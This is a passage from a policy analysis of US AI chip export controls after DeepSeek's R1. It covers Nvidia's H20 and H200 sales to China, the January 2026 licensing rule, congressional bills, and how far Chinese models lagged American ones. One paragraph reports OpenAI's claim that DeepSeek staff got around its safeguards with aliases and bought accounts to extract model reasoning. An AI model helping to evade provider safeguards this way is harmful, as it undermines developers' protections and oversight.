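where both methods must reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means that the new method halves the computing required, and a gain below 1 means that it makes training less efficient. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed had gains of less than 2, although one of them also made training two to four times faster by moving data more efficiently.

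They then trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time.

| Change | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (record the positions of tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
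| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored keys and values) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (consults only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that chip controls could slow progress but not stop it, because some advances work even on modest hardware. They also found that the most valuable advances tend to need a lot of computing power, which controls can limit.

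The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. The two compute-dependent methods improved with scale but never beat the baseline, and the team could not test mixture of experts. The combined gain from the three compute-independent changes fell by almost half in the larger model, although by definition it should have stayed about the same. V3 uses more than 300 times as many parameters per token as the larger test model, so extrapolating to V3 is risky.

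Even if the classification is right, it helps the case for controls less than it seems to. Sanderson and colleagues say that mixture of experts helps most in models trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. That threshold is 3 percent of V3's training compute, or about 40 hours on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. No realistic chip control would have kept a well-funded Chinese company below it. Controls could still matter for future methods that help only at much larger scales.

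### Lost sales and Chinese chips

Brookings also warned that broad controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia's accounts, as compiled by Allen, show that its billings to customers in China and Hong Kong rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, before the controls, to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Over the same period, China's share of its revenue fell from 26 to 13 percent. Nvidia would presumably have sold more to China without the controls, but it could not make enough AI chips to meet demand. Allen therefore argues that any chips it did not sell to China went to other buyers, most of them American. If he is right, the controls cost Nvidia little during the shortage and also helped American laboratories.

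The argument is weaker for chips that Nvidia had already built for China, and it leaves out the longer-term risk that Chinese buyers switch to Huawei. Allen considered China's own chip industry a greater challenge than DeepSeek. His sources said that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had bought American equipment from other Chinese firms and expected to produce 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Lin and Heim were less impressed, noting that Huawei's 2022 AI chip was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation.

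The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, but China's effort to make advanced chips had begun earlier. SMIC opened its advanced production line in July 2021, more than a year before the United States broadly restricted chipmaking equipment.

### What officials did, and whether they cited DeepSeek

Between January and May 2025, American politicians and agencies took several steps that commentators linked to DeepSeek.

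| Date | Act | Did officials name DeepSeek? | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Trump's "wake-up call" speech | Yes | American companies must compete |
| 29 January | Senator Hawley's bill | Yes | Keep American money, data and technology out of Chinese AI |
| From late January | Bans on government devices | Yes | Security of users' data |
| 9 April | Licence requirement for the H20 | No | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
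| 16 April | House Select Committee report | Yes | Data, censorship, copying and chips |
| 13 May | Rescission of the AI Diffusion Framework | No | Burden on companies, relations with other countries |

Officials named DeepSeek in speeches, bills, reports and bans on its app, but not when they announced the two decisions that changed the chip rules.

On the day of the sell-off, Trump told House Republicans that the release should remind American industries to be "laser-focused" on winning, and he welcomed a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive" (*Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, Fortune, 2025). He did not call for tighter or looser chip controls. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI (Meyer, Fortune, 2025). Trump had revoked it on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, but not because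 of the model.

*DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, reported on 30 January that lawmakers and companies were calling for tighter chip controls. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, told senators at his confirmation hearing that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and that China should stop using American tools to compete with America.

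Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, proposed the broadest restrictions. His bill would have banned trade in AI technology with China in both directions, along with joint research and American investment in Chinese AI. TechInformed (2025) reported that it could have made downloading a model such as R1 a crime, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Hawley's office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). But the bill had no cosponsors and no companion bill in the House, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025), so it is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole wanted.

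### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did so in February. Australia and Taiwan imposed similar bans on their own agencies. These governments were worried mainly about data, because the app sends users' chat histories, device details and typing patterns to China, where the law can compel companies to hand data to the state.

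That concern applies to the app and to DeepSeek's own online service. Someone who downloads R1's weights and runs them on an American server sends no data to DeepSeek. The bans therefore did little to slow the spread of the model's capabilities, and the reason for them didn't depend on how much DeepSeek's training cost. They were more like earlier bans on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, than like chip controls.

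### The H20 licence requirement

On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed the decision the next day and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention DeepSeek.

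There was a case for restricting the H20 even without DeepSeek. The chip contained plenty of the high-bandwidth memory that BIS had barred from export to China in December 2024, so, as RAND pointed out, Chinese companies could get the memory by buying the chip. The shift towards inference, which made the H20 more useful, had also begun with OpenAI's o1, before DeepSeek released R1. Trade policy may have contributed to the restriction too, since Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent on the day Nvidia received its notice.

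DeepSeek made the H20 a better-known target. Amodei and RAND called for restrictions on it in essays about DeepSeek, and SemiAnalysis had listed it as the most common chip in DeepSeek's fleet. DeepSeek probably strengthened an existing case for the requirement, but there is no public evidence that it was decisive.

### The House Select Committee's report

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report on DeepSeek on 16 April, the day after Nvidia's disclosure. The report recommended restricting the H20, but it cannot have prompted the licence requirement, because the government had told Nvidia of the requirement a week earlier. The committee's Republicans and Democrats jointly called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four main accusations.

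The committee said DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to the state-owned China Mobile, though it acknowledged that the extent of the transfers was unconfirmed. It also said the chatbot altered or suppressed 85 percent of its answers on subjects politically sensitive in China. Neither accusation has much to do with how DeepSeek built its models or with American chips.

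The third accusation was that DeepSeek had very likely used distillation to copy American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee added that the employees had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts. If true, this is stronger evidence than the fact that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which it could have learned from web pages in its training data. But OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the committee did not publish the underlying records. The report's summary calls the distillation "unlawful", while the detailed finding refers to violations of companies' terms of service. Allen cites lawyers who doubt that suing over such violations would protect developers enough.

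In its fourth accusation, the House Select Committee on the CCP repeated SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 chips and said DeepSeek used tens of thousands that were "currently restricted" from export. That wording covers both chips that were illegal to export when sold and chips that BIS restricted later. Of the four types on the list, only the H100, an estimated 10,000 of the chips, had never been legal to sell in China. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee went further and said DeepSeek had reportedly developed its model using more than 60,000 chips. But SemiAnalysis's estimate was for the company's whole fleet, and DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips.

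The committee pointed to Singapore as a possible route for chips to reach China. Allen reports that customers there accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's billing in the year to January 2025, but only 2 percent of its shipments. The gap is a reason to check where the chips went, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because a company can pay through a Singapore office for chips it uses legally elsewhere. Singapore had also charged three men in a case that the committee linked to DeepSeek. Allen says only that they were accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China.

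The House Select Committee on China proposed more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers and technology that would let officials verify a chip's location. It also wanted controls on remote access to chips, which Chinese companies could still rent abroad, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. Unlike the bans on DeepSeek's app, a purchasing ban could cover copies of a Chinese model that run entirely on American servers. FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) reports that the committee also opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales across Asia.

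### The end of the AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not argue that DeepSeek had made the rule obsolete.

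In January Winter-Levy had expected industry to use DeepSeek's success to argue for scrapping the Framework. He thought scrapping it would be a mistake, because the rule relied largely on America's advantage in chips, which DeepSeek had not removed. Companies and foreign governments had objected to the rule before most people in Washington had heard of R1, so its critics did not need DeepSeek's success to argue against it.

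BIS did not relax its position on China when it rescinded the Framework. It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, guidance described in The Sun's *Huawei founder says chips still lag one generation behind US*. It also warned them against letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models. Most of the world no longer faced the Framework's quotas, but the H20 requirement for China remained in force until the administration allowed sales to resume that summer.

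## Chip sales to China reopened, July 2025 to January 2026

### The H20 assurance and the 15 percent payment

Nvidia had been unable to sell its H20 chip in China since April 2025, when the American government began requiring licences. On 14 July the company announced that officials had promised to grant them. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the news on Chinese state television. AMD received the same promise for its China chip. Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) that the decision could add billions of dollars to Nvidia's revenue that year by reviving orders the company had considered lost.

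BIS began issuing the promised licences in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

The payment was unusual because it had no bearing on security. A chip is as useful to the Chinese army whether or not the seller shares the proceeds with the US government. The payment was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia said at the end of August that the government had still not published a regulation for the arrangement.

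### Beijing's discouragement of purchases

China then discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which had much of the same effect as the April restriction. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. Over the next few weeks officials pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

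Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, when its data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion. Fifteen percent of those H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million.

Officials in Beijing had several reasons to object. Howard Lutnick, by then Commerce Secretary, had said on television in July that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that America wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. American lawmakers were also proposing to make chips report their location, which gave the security complaint some basis. But the lasting reason was probably that China was trying to build up Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which needed customers.

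### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 percent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin.

Allowing sales of the H200 was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales to resume in July. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule, and it had been legal to sell in China until April. The H200 had never been legal to sell there without a licence. It calculates as fast as the H100 and 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and has more memory than either.

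The government also changed how it collected its share. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could charge a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and would not otherwise need to enter the country. Taxing them as imports avoids, at least formally, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

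### What the January 2026 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January 2026 by publishing *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Companies still needed a licence for every export of these chips to China, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that met two limits. Total processing performance had to be below 21,000, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, had to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

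TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the H200 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the chip handles them twice as fast. The other figures below apply the same calculation to the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
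|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X, an example given in the rule, only just qualifies. Both eligible chips far exceed the 2023 rule's TPP threshold of 4,800.

The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevented Nvidia from repeating the approach it had taken with the A800, H800 and H20. The volume cap limited exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the application date. A chip with no American sales would therefore have an allowance of zero.

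BIS described the cap in two ways. The introduction to the rule counts products shipped, while the regulation itself counts their combined TPP. For a single model the two are equivalent:

N(China) × TPP ≤ ½ × N(US) × TPP

For a single product, TPP cancels out, so the cap is half the number of chips sold to Americans. The result could differ if an exporter were allowed to pool several models. Suppose it had sold Americans 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 8,000. Their combined TPP is 2.4 billion, so the cap would be 1.2 billion, enough for 75,000 of the faster chips. Counting each product separately would allow only 50,000 of them.

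Exporters also had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert manufacturing capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users. The capacity requirement is hard to meet because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes. Exporters could meet it most easily by selling chips they already had in stock.

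The conditions excluded military and intelligence users and companies on certain American blacklists. The buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent any of these groups from using the chips remotely. The exporter had to describe the security of the building that would house the chips and list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent laboratory based in the United States then had to test a sample from each shipment there to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than stated in the application.

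One condition covered buyers that rented out the chips. The exporter had to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers would transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agreed. Read literally, this would stop a laboratory that rented H200s from a Chinese cloud company from publishing its model for anyone to download, though it is hard to see how an American exporter could enforce that.

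The relaxation covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Exports from other countries stayed under the presumption of denial, as did exports to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Tencent might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shenzhen, but probably not in Malaysia.

BIS justified the change in general terms, calling it necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The rule did not mention DeepSeek, Chinese models, Huawei, rare earths or the 25 percent payment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was slightly more specific in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He said controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", so he was measuring leadership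 by American technology's share of use.

### A legal route from foreign chips to relaxation

Under American export rules, the spread of technology could already be a reason to relax controls. The restrictions on chips and equipment for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking provide for case-by-case review where a foreign-made product performs the same function and does not itself need a licence under those restrictions.

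BIS opened H200 sales through a separate paragraph that it added beside this provision. The new paragraph depends on the limits and certifications, not on whether China has an equivalent chip. Using the existing provision would have been difficult. Huawei's Ascend chips are the obvious candidates for an equivalent, but in May 2025 BIS had warned that using them could violate American controls. The chips covered by the provision also face a second set of restrictions with no such exception, so an application could satisfy the provision and still face a presumption of denial.

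DeepSeek's models could not have triggered the provision either, because it compares one product with another that does the same job, and a language model does not do the job of a chip. R1 could show that a laboratory needed fewer chips than people had thought, but that is not a factor under the law. Only the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework had a mechanism that a better open model could trigger, and it applied to model weights.

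### The dependence argument

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that selling chips to China would protect American leadership. Developers usually write AI software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, the company's programming platform. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting some of that software, so a developer who can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. They argued that if Nvidia left, Chinese engineers would do that work, improve Huawei's tools, and eventually give Huawei a product it could sell in other countries. Sales to China would also deny Huawei revenue that it could spend on better chips. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

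The software part of the argument is plausible. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips in 2025, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training. Chinese open-weight models also spread worldwide, so it matters to Nvidia whether their developers optimise them for its chips or for Huawei's.

Whether sales slow Huawei down depends on what limits it. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take no customers away. Let D be the number of chips Chinese companies want, K the number domestic firms can make, and M the number imported, all measured in H200 equivalents. The domestic sales lost to imports are then

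max(0, K + M − D)

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each matched an H200 (a generous assumption), no other Chinese firm made any, and Chinese companies wanted a million, China could import 800,000 before Huawei lost any sales. Importing 500,000 would more than triple China's supply. The government added the cap and licensing conditions to protect American supply, but they also made it less likely that sales would be large enough to hurt Huawei.

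Beijing can also choose how dependent its companies become on foreign chips. If it allows foreign chips in only where domestic ones fall short, China gets the computing power and Huawei keeps its customers. By August 2026 Beijing was doing something like this. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was licensing H200 imports case by case while domestic chips took over its market.

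Dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it might stop selling them, but each time it does, Chinese companies have more reason to prepare for the next cutoff. By January 2026, they had seen Washington leave the H20 on sale, restrict it and allow it again within a year.

### How much computing was at stake

Opponents of the sales argued that China already had talented researchers, plenty of data and enough electricity, and that chips were the input it lacked most. Liang Wenfeng's 2024 complaint about chip bans supports their argument. In their view, the sales would ease the one shortage American policy could maintain.

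The American government cleared Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies. If all ten had the same limit, the total would be a million chips, five times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. Under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia could export that many only if it had sold two million H200s for use in the United States.

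An H200 calculates as fast as the H800s that trained V3. At the average speed those chips reached, based on DeepSeek's figures, 100,000 H200s could complete V3's pre-training in just over a day. In about 34 days, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Framework would have restricted a closed model's weights. Both would take longer in practice, because a run on that many chips is harder to keep efficient and because ByteDance and Tencent also need chips to serve their users.

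A million H200s would also approach the scale that Amodei had wanted to keep from China. But Chinese laboratories would have been buying chips a generation older than those American laboratories were installing. H200 sales add more to China's computing power than to its ability to match the largest American training runs, and the chips are especially useful for inference.

### Deliveries

Very few of these chips arrived in the first half of 2026. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). None had been delivered by May, although the Commerce Department had already approved Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Kessler's count included Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain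 ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, a tenth of what Washington allowed. Deccan Chronicle reported that Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers and had told companies they could ship chips to Hong Kong.

Sending chips to Hong Kong was a convenient way to satisfy conflicting American and Chinese rules. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there could qualify for case-by-case review, while chips sent to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore could not. China treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory, so chips there did not count as imports to the mainland. But Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent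 take deliveries*.

Sales then rose faster than Nvidia had expected. Its late-August forecast included no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That would be roughly 90,000 to 120,000 chips at $20,000 to $27,000 each, the range implied by the earlier estimates of DeepSeek's hardware costs, though the number could be lower if the total includes other equipment.

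This was about twice the number of Hopper chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to in early 2025, and all of it arrived in a few months. The sales made up only 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. China and Hong Kong had accounted for 13 percent of its total revenue in the year to January 2025.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. BIS had issued new restrictions the day before.

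### Why Washington reopened sales

Of the possible causes of the reopening, Chinese progress would best fit the idea that diffusion loosens controls. Sacks said in 2025 that Chinese models were only months behind American ones and that Huawei was catching up in chips. Before the December decision, White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed about as well as Nvidia's best Blackwell system. But Huawei's system used 384 chips, while Nvidia's used 72. Huawei could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which is of limited help to a country short of chips.

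The timing also counts against this explanation, at least for the H20. The government restricted the chip in April 2025 and promised licences for it in July. R1 had been available since January, and Huawei's chips did not improve much between April and July, so neither can explain why the government reversed itself.

In April China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, cars and missiles. China dominates their processing, and factories elsewhere soon ran short. American and Chinese negotiators agreed in June to restore the supply. Lutnick said in July that the H20 sales were connected to the agreement on magnets.

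The H200 decision came about in a similar way. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October, and China suspended wider rare-earth restrictions for a year. Less than six weeks later, Trump announced the H200 sales and said he had informed Xi.

Washington's treatment of DeepSeek also suggests that the company's success was not driving policy towards China, since DeepSeek would otherwise have been an obvious candidate for the Entity List, an export blacklist. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the department had added no Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said Trump had turned export controls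 into "a bargaining chip", according to AsiaOne. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

Lobbying helps explain why chips were part of the bargain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China* reported that Nvidia had taken a large write-off on the H20. Huang met Trump shortly before the July announcement, and Ya Libnan reports that the January 2026 rule also followed months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia wanted the sales whatever happened to rare earths, while Trump's negotiators needed something to offer. The two motives reinforced each other, and their effects are difficult to separate.

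Government revenue was at most a minor motive. A 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is trivial in the federal budget. The 15 percent arrangement came after the July promise, so it cannot have prompted that promise. The payments probably mattered more for presenting the sales as a good deal for taxpayers.

Trade talks and lobbying therefore explain the timing of both decisions better than progress in Chinese chips and models does. That progress still gave officials a security argument for a decision they had other reasons to make, and it may have influenced which chip they chose. Offering the H20 again would have been pointless after Beijing had discouraged its purchase, and Huawei's progress made it easier to argue for offering a better chip.

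### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress, including Republicans, opposed the sales. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Banks as saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him. The January rule included a version of his idea, requiring exporters to certify that they would not delay American orders.

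Banks then backed the AI OVERWATCH Act. He got it into the Senate's draft of the next defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Supporters favour attaching it to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year, so opponents cannot easily block the bill over a single provision.

By November 2025, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

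| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track where advanced chips are |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment bound for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips abroad |

The immediate reason for the surge in support was a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the American government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang resigned and returned 11 days later (Betz 2026, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*). During those days, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing in Congress for limiting China's access. The bills predated the scandal, but it improved their chances of passing.

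Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to put three bills into the defence package. The AI OVERWATCH Act now also contained language on remote access, but none of these measures was law yet.

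As Faisal describes it, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. BIS's policy was already to refuse licences for the banned chips by default, so the ban would mainly stop the president from offering them in a future trade deal. H200 sales could continue, but each licence would be subject to the 30-day congressional review.

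## How far behind Chinese models stayed after R1

David Sacks argued in 2025 that Chinese models were only months behind American ones. Most later measurements are consistent with this. In 2026 they showed that the lag was between three and eight months, similar to the lag when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was unusually close to the frontier. The gap widened during 2025, and several Chinese laboratories then narrowed it again.

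### DeepSeek's models after R1

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an improved version of R1, on 28 May 2025. V3.1 followed on 21 August and could either answer at once, as V3 did, or reason at length first. V3.2, which DeepSeek finished on 1 December, used a more efficient form of attention.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The table uses the index to compare each DeepSeek model with the best American model available on the day of its release. The score for o1 comes from Epoch AI's separate analysis of the frontier, where scores can differ from those in the index by a few tenths of a point.

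| DeepSeek model | Release | Score | Best American model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 | 3.4 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 | 5.0 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 138.5 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11.5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 9.4 |

The original V3 scored about 133, nearly ten points behind o1. R1 closed most of that gap within a month, but by the end of 2025 DeepSeek was about as far behind as it had been with V3. This fits Amodei's prediction that R1's near-parity with o1 would end once American companies spent more on reinforcement learning.

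V3.1's score is the least certain of the four, with a margin of error from 135 to 143. V3.1 did better in tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department. It fixed 55 percent of a set of real software bugs, against 45 percent for R1-0528 and 25 percent for R1. GPT-5 fixed 63 percent.

DeepSeek also lost its clear lead within China. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI took this as a sign that more Chinese companies could now build models that rank among the country's best.

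DeepSeek regained first place with V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026 and in final form that summer. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, part of its smaller and cheaper line. It has a new architecture, needs less memory, and can handle input other than text. An update on 17 October added more reinforcement learning on coding.

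### V4 and GLM-5.2 in American government tests

CAISI estimates a model's ability in the way that examiners estimate a student's from questions of varying difficulty. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points means about 14 times the odds. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time.

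CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore eight months behind. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about equal to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, a lag of six months. Zhipu had placed its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8.

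The apparent improvement from eight months to six may be partly due to a change of tests. V4 had done badly at abstract reasoning, which CAISI left out of its results for GLM-5.2. On the eight tests CAISI gave both models, GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on hacking challenges, which it solved 39 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for V4.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a combined score for reasoning, coding and knowledge. According to Taboga, K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was comparable to GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old at the time. It came second to Fable 5 in a test of long office projects that produce spreadsheets, memos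 and presentations.

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. On the tests Moonshot itself chose, K3 was therefore slightly better than OpenAI's best model and clearly worse than Anthropic's.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, he put the model at least four months behind and guessed six. He thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that its scores came from running it at maximum effort, where it uses many more tokens than American models do in similar tests.

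K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American testing bodies, tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

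### Estimates of the lag

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported another estimate, from the software organisation Mozilla, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The table lists it with the others.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
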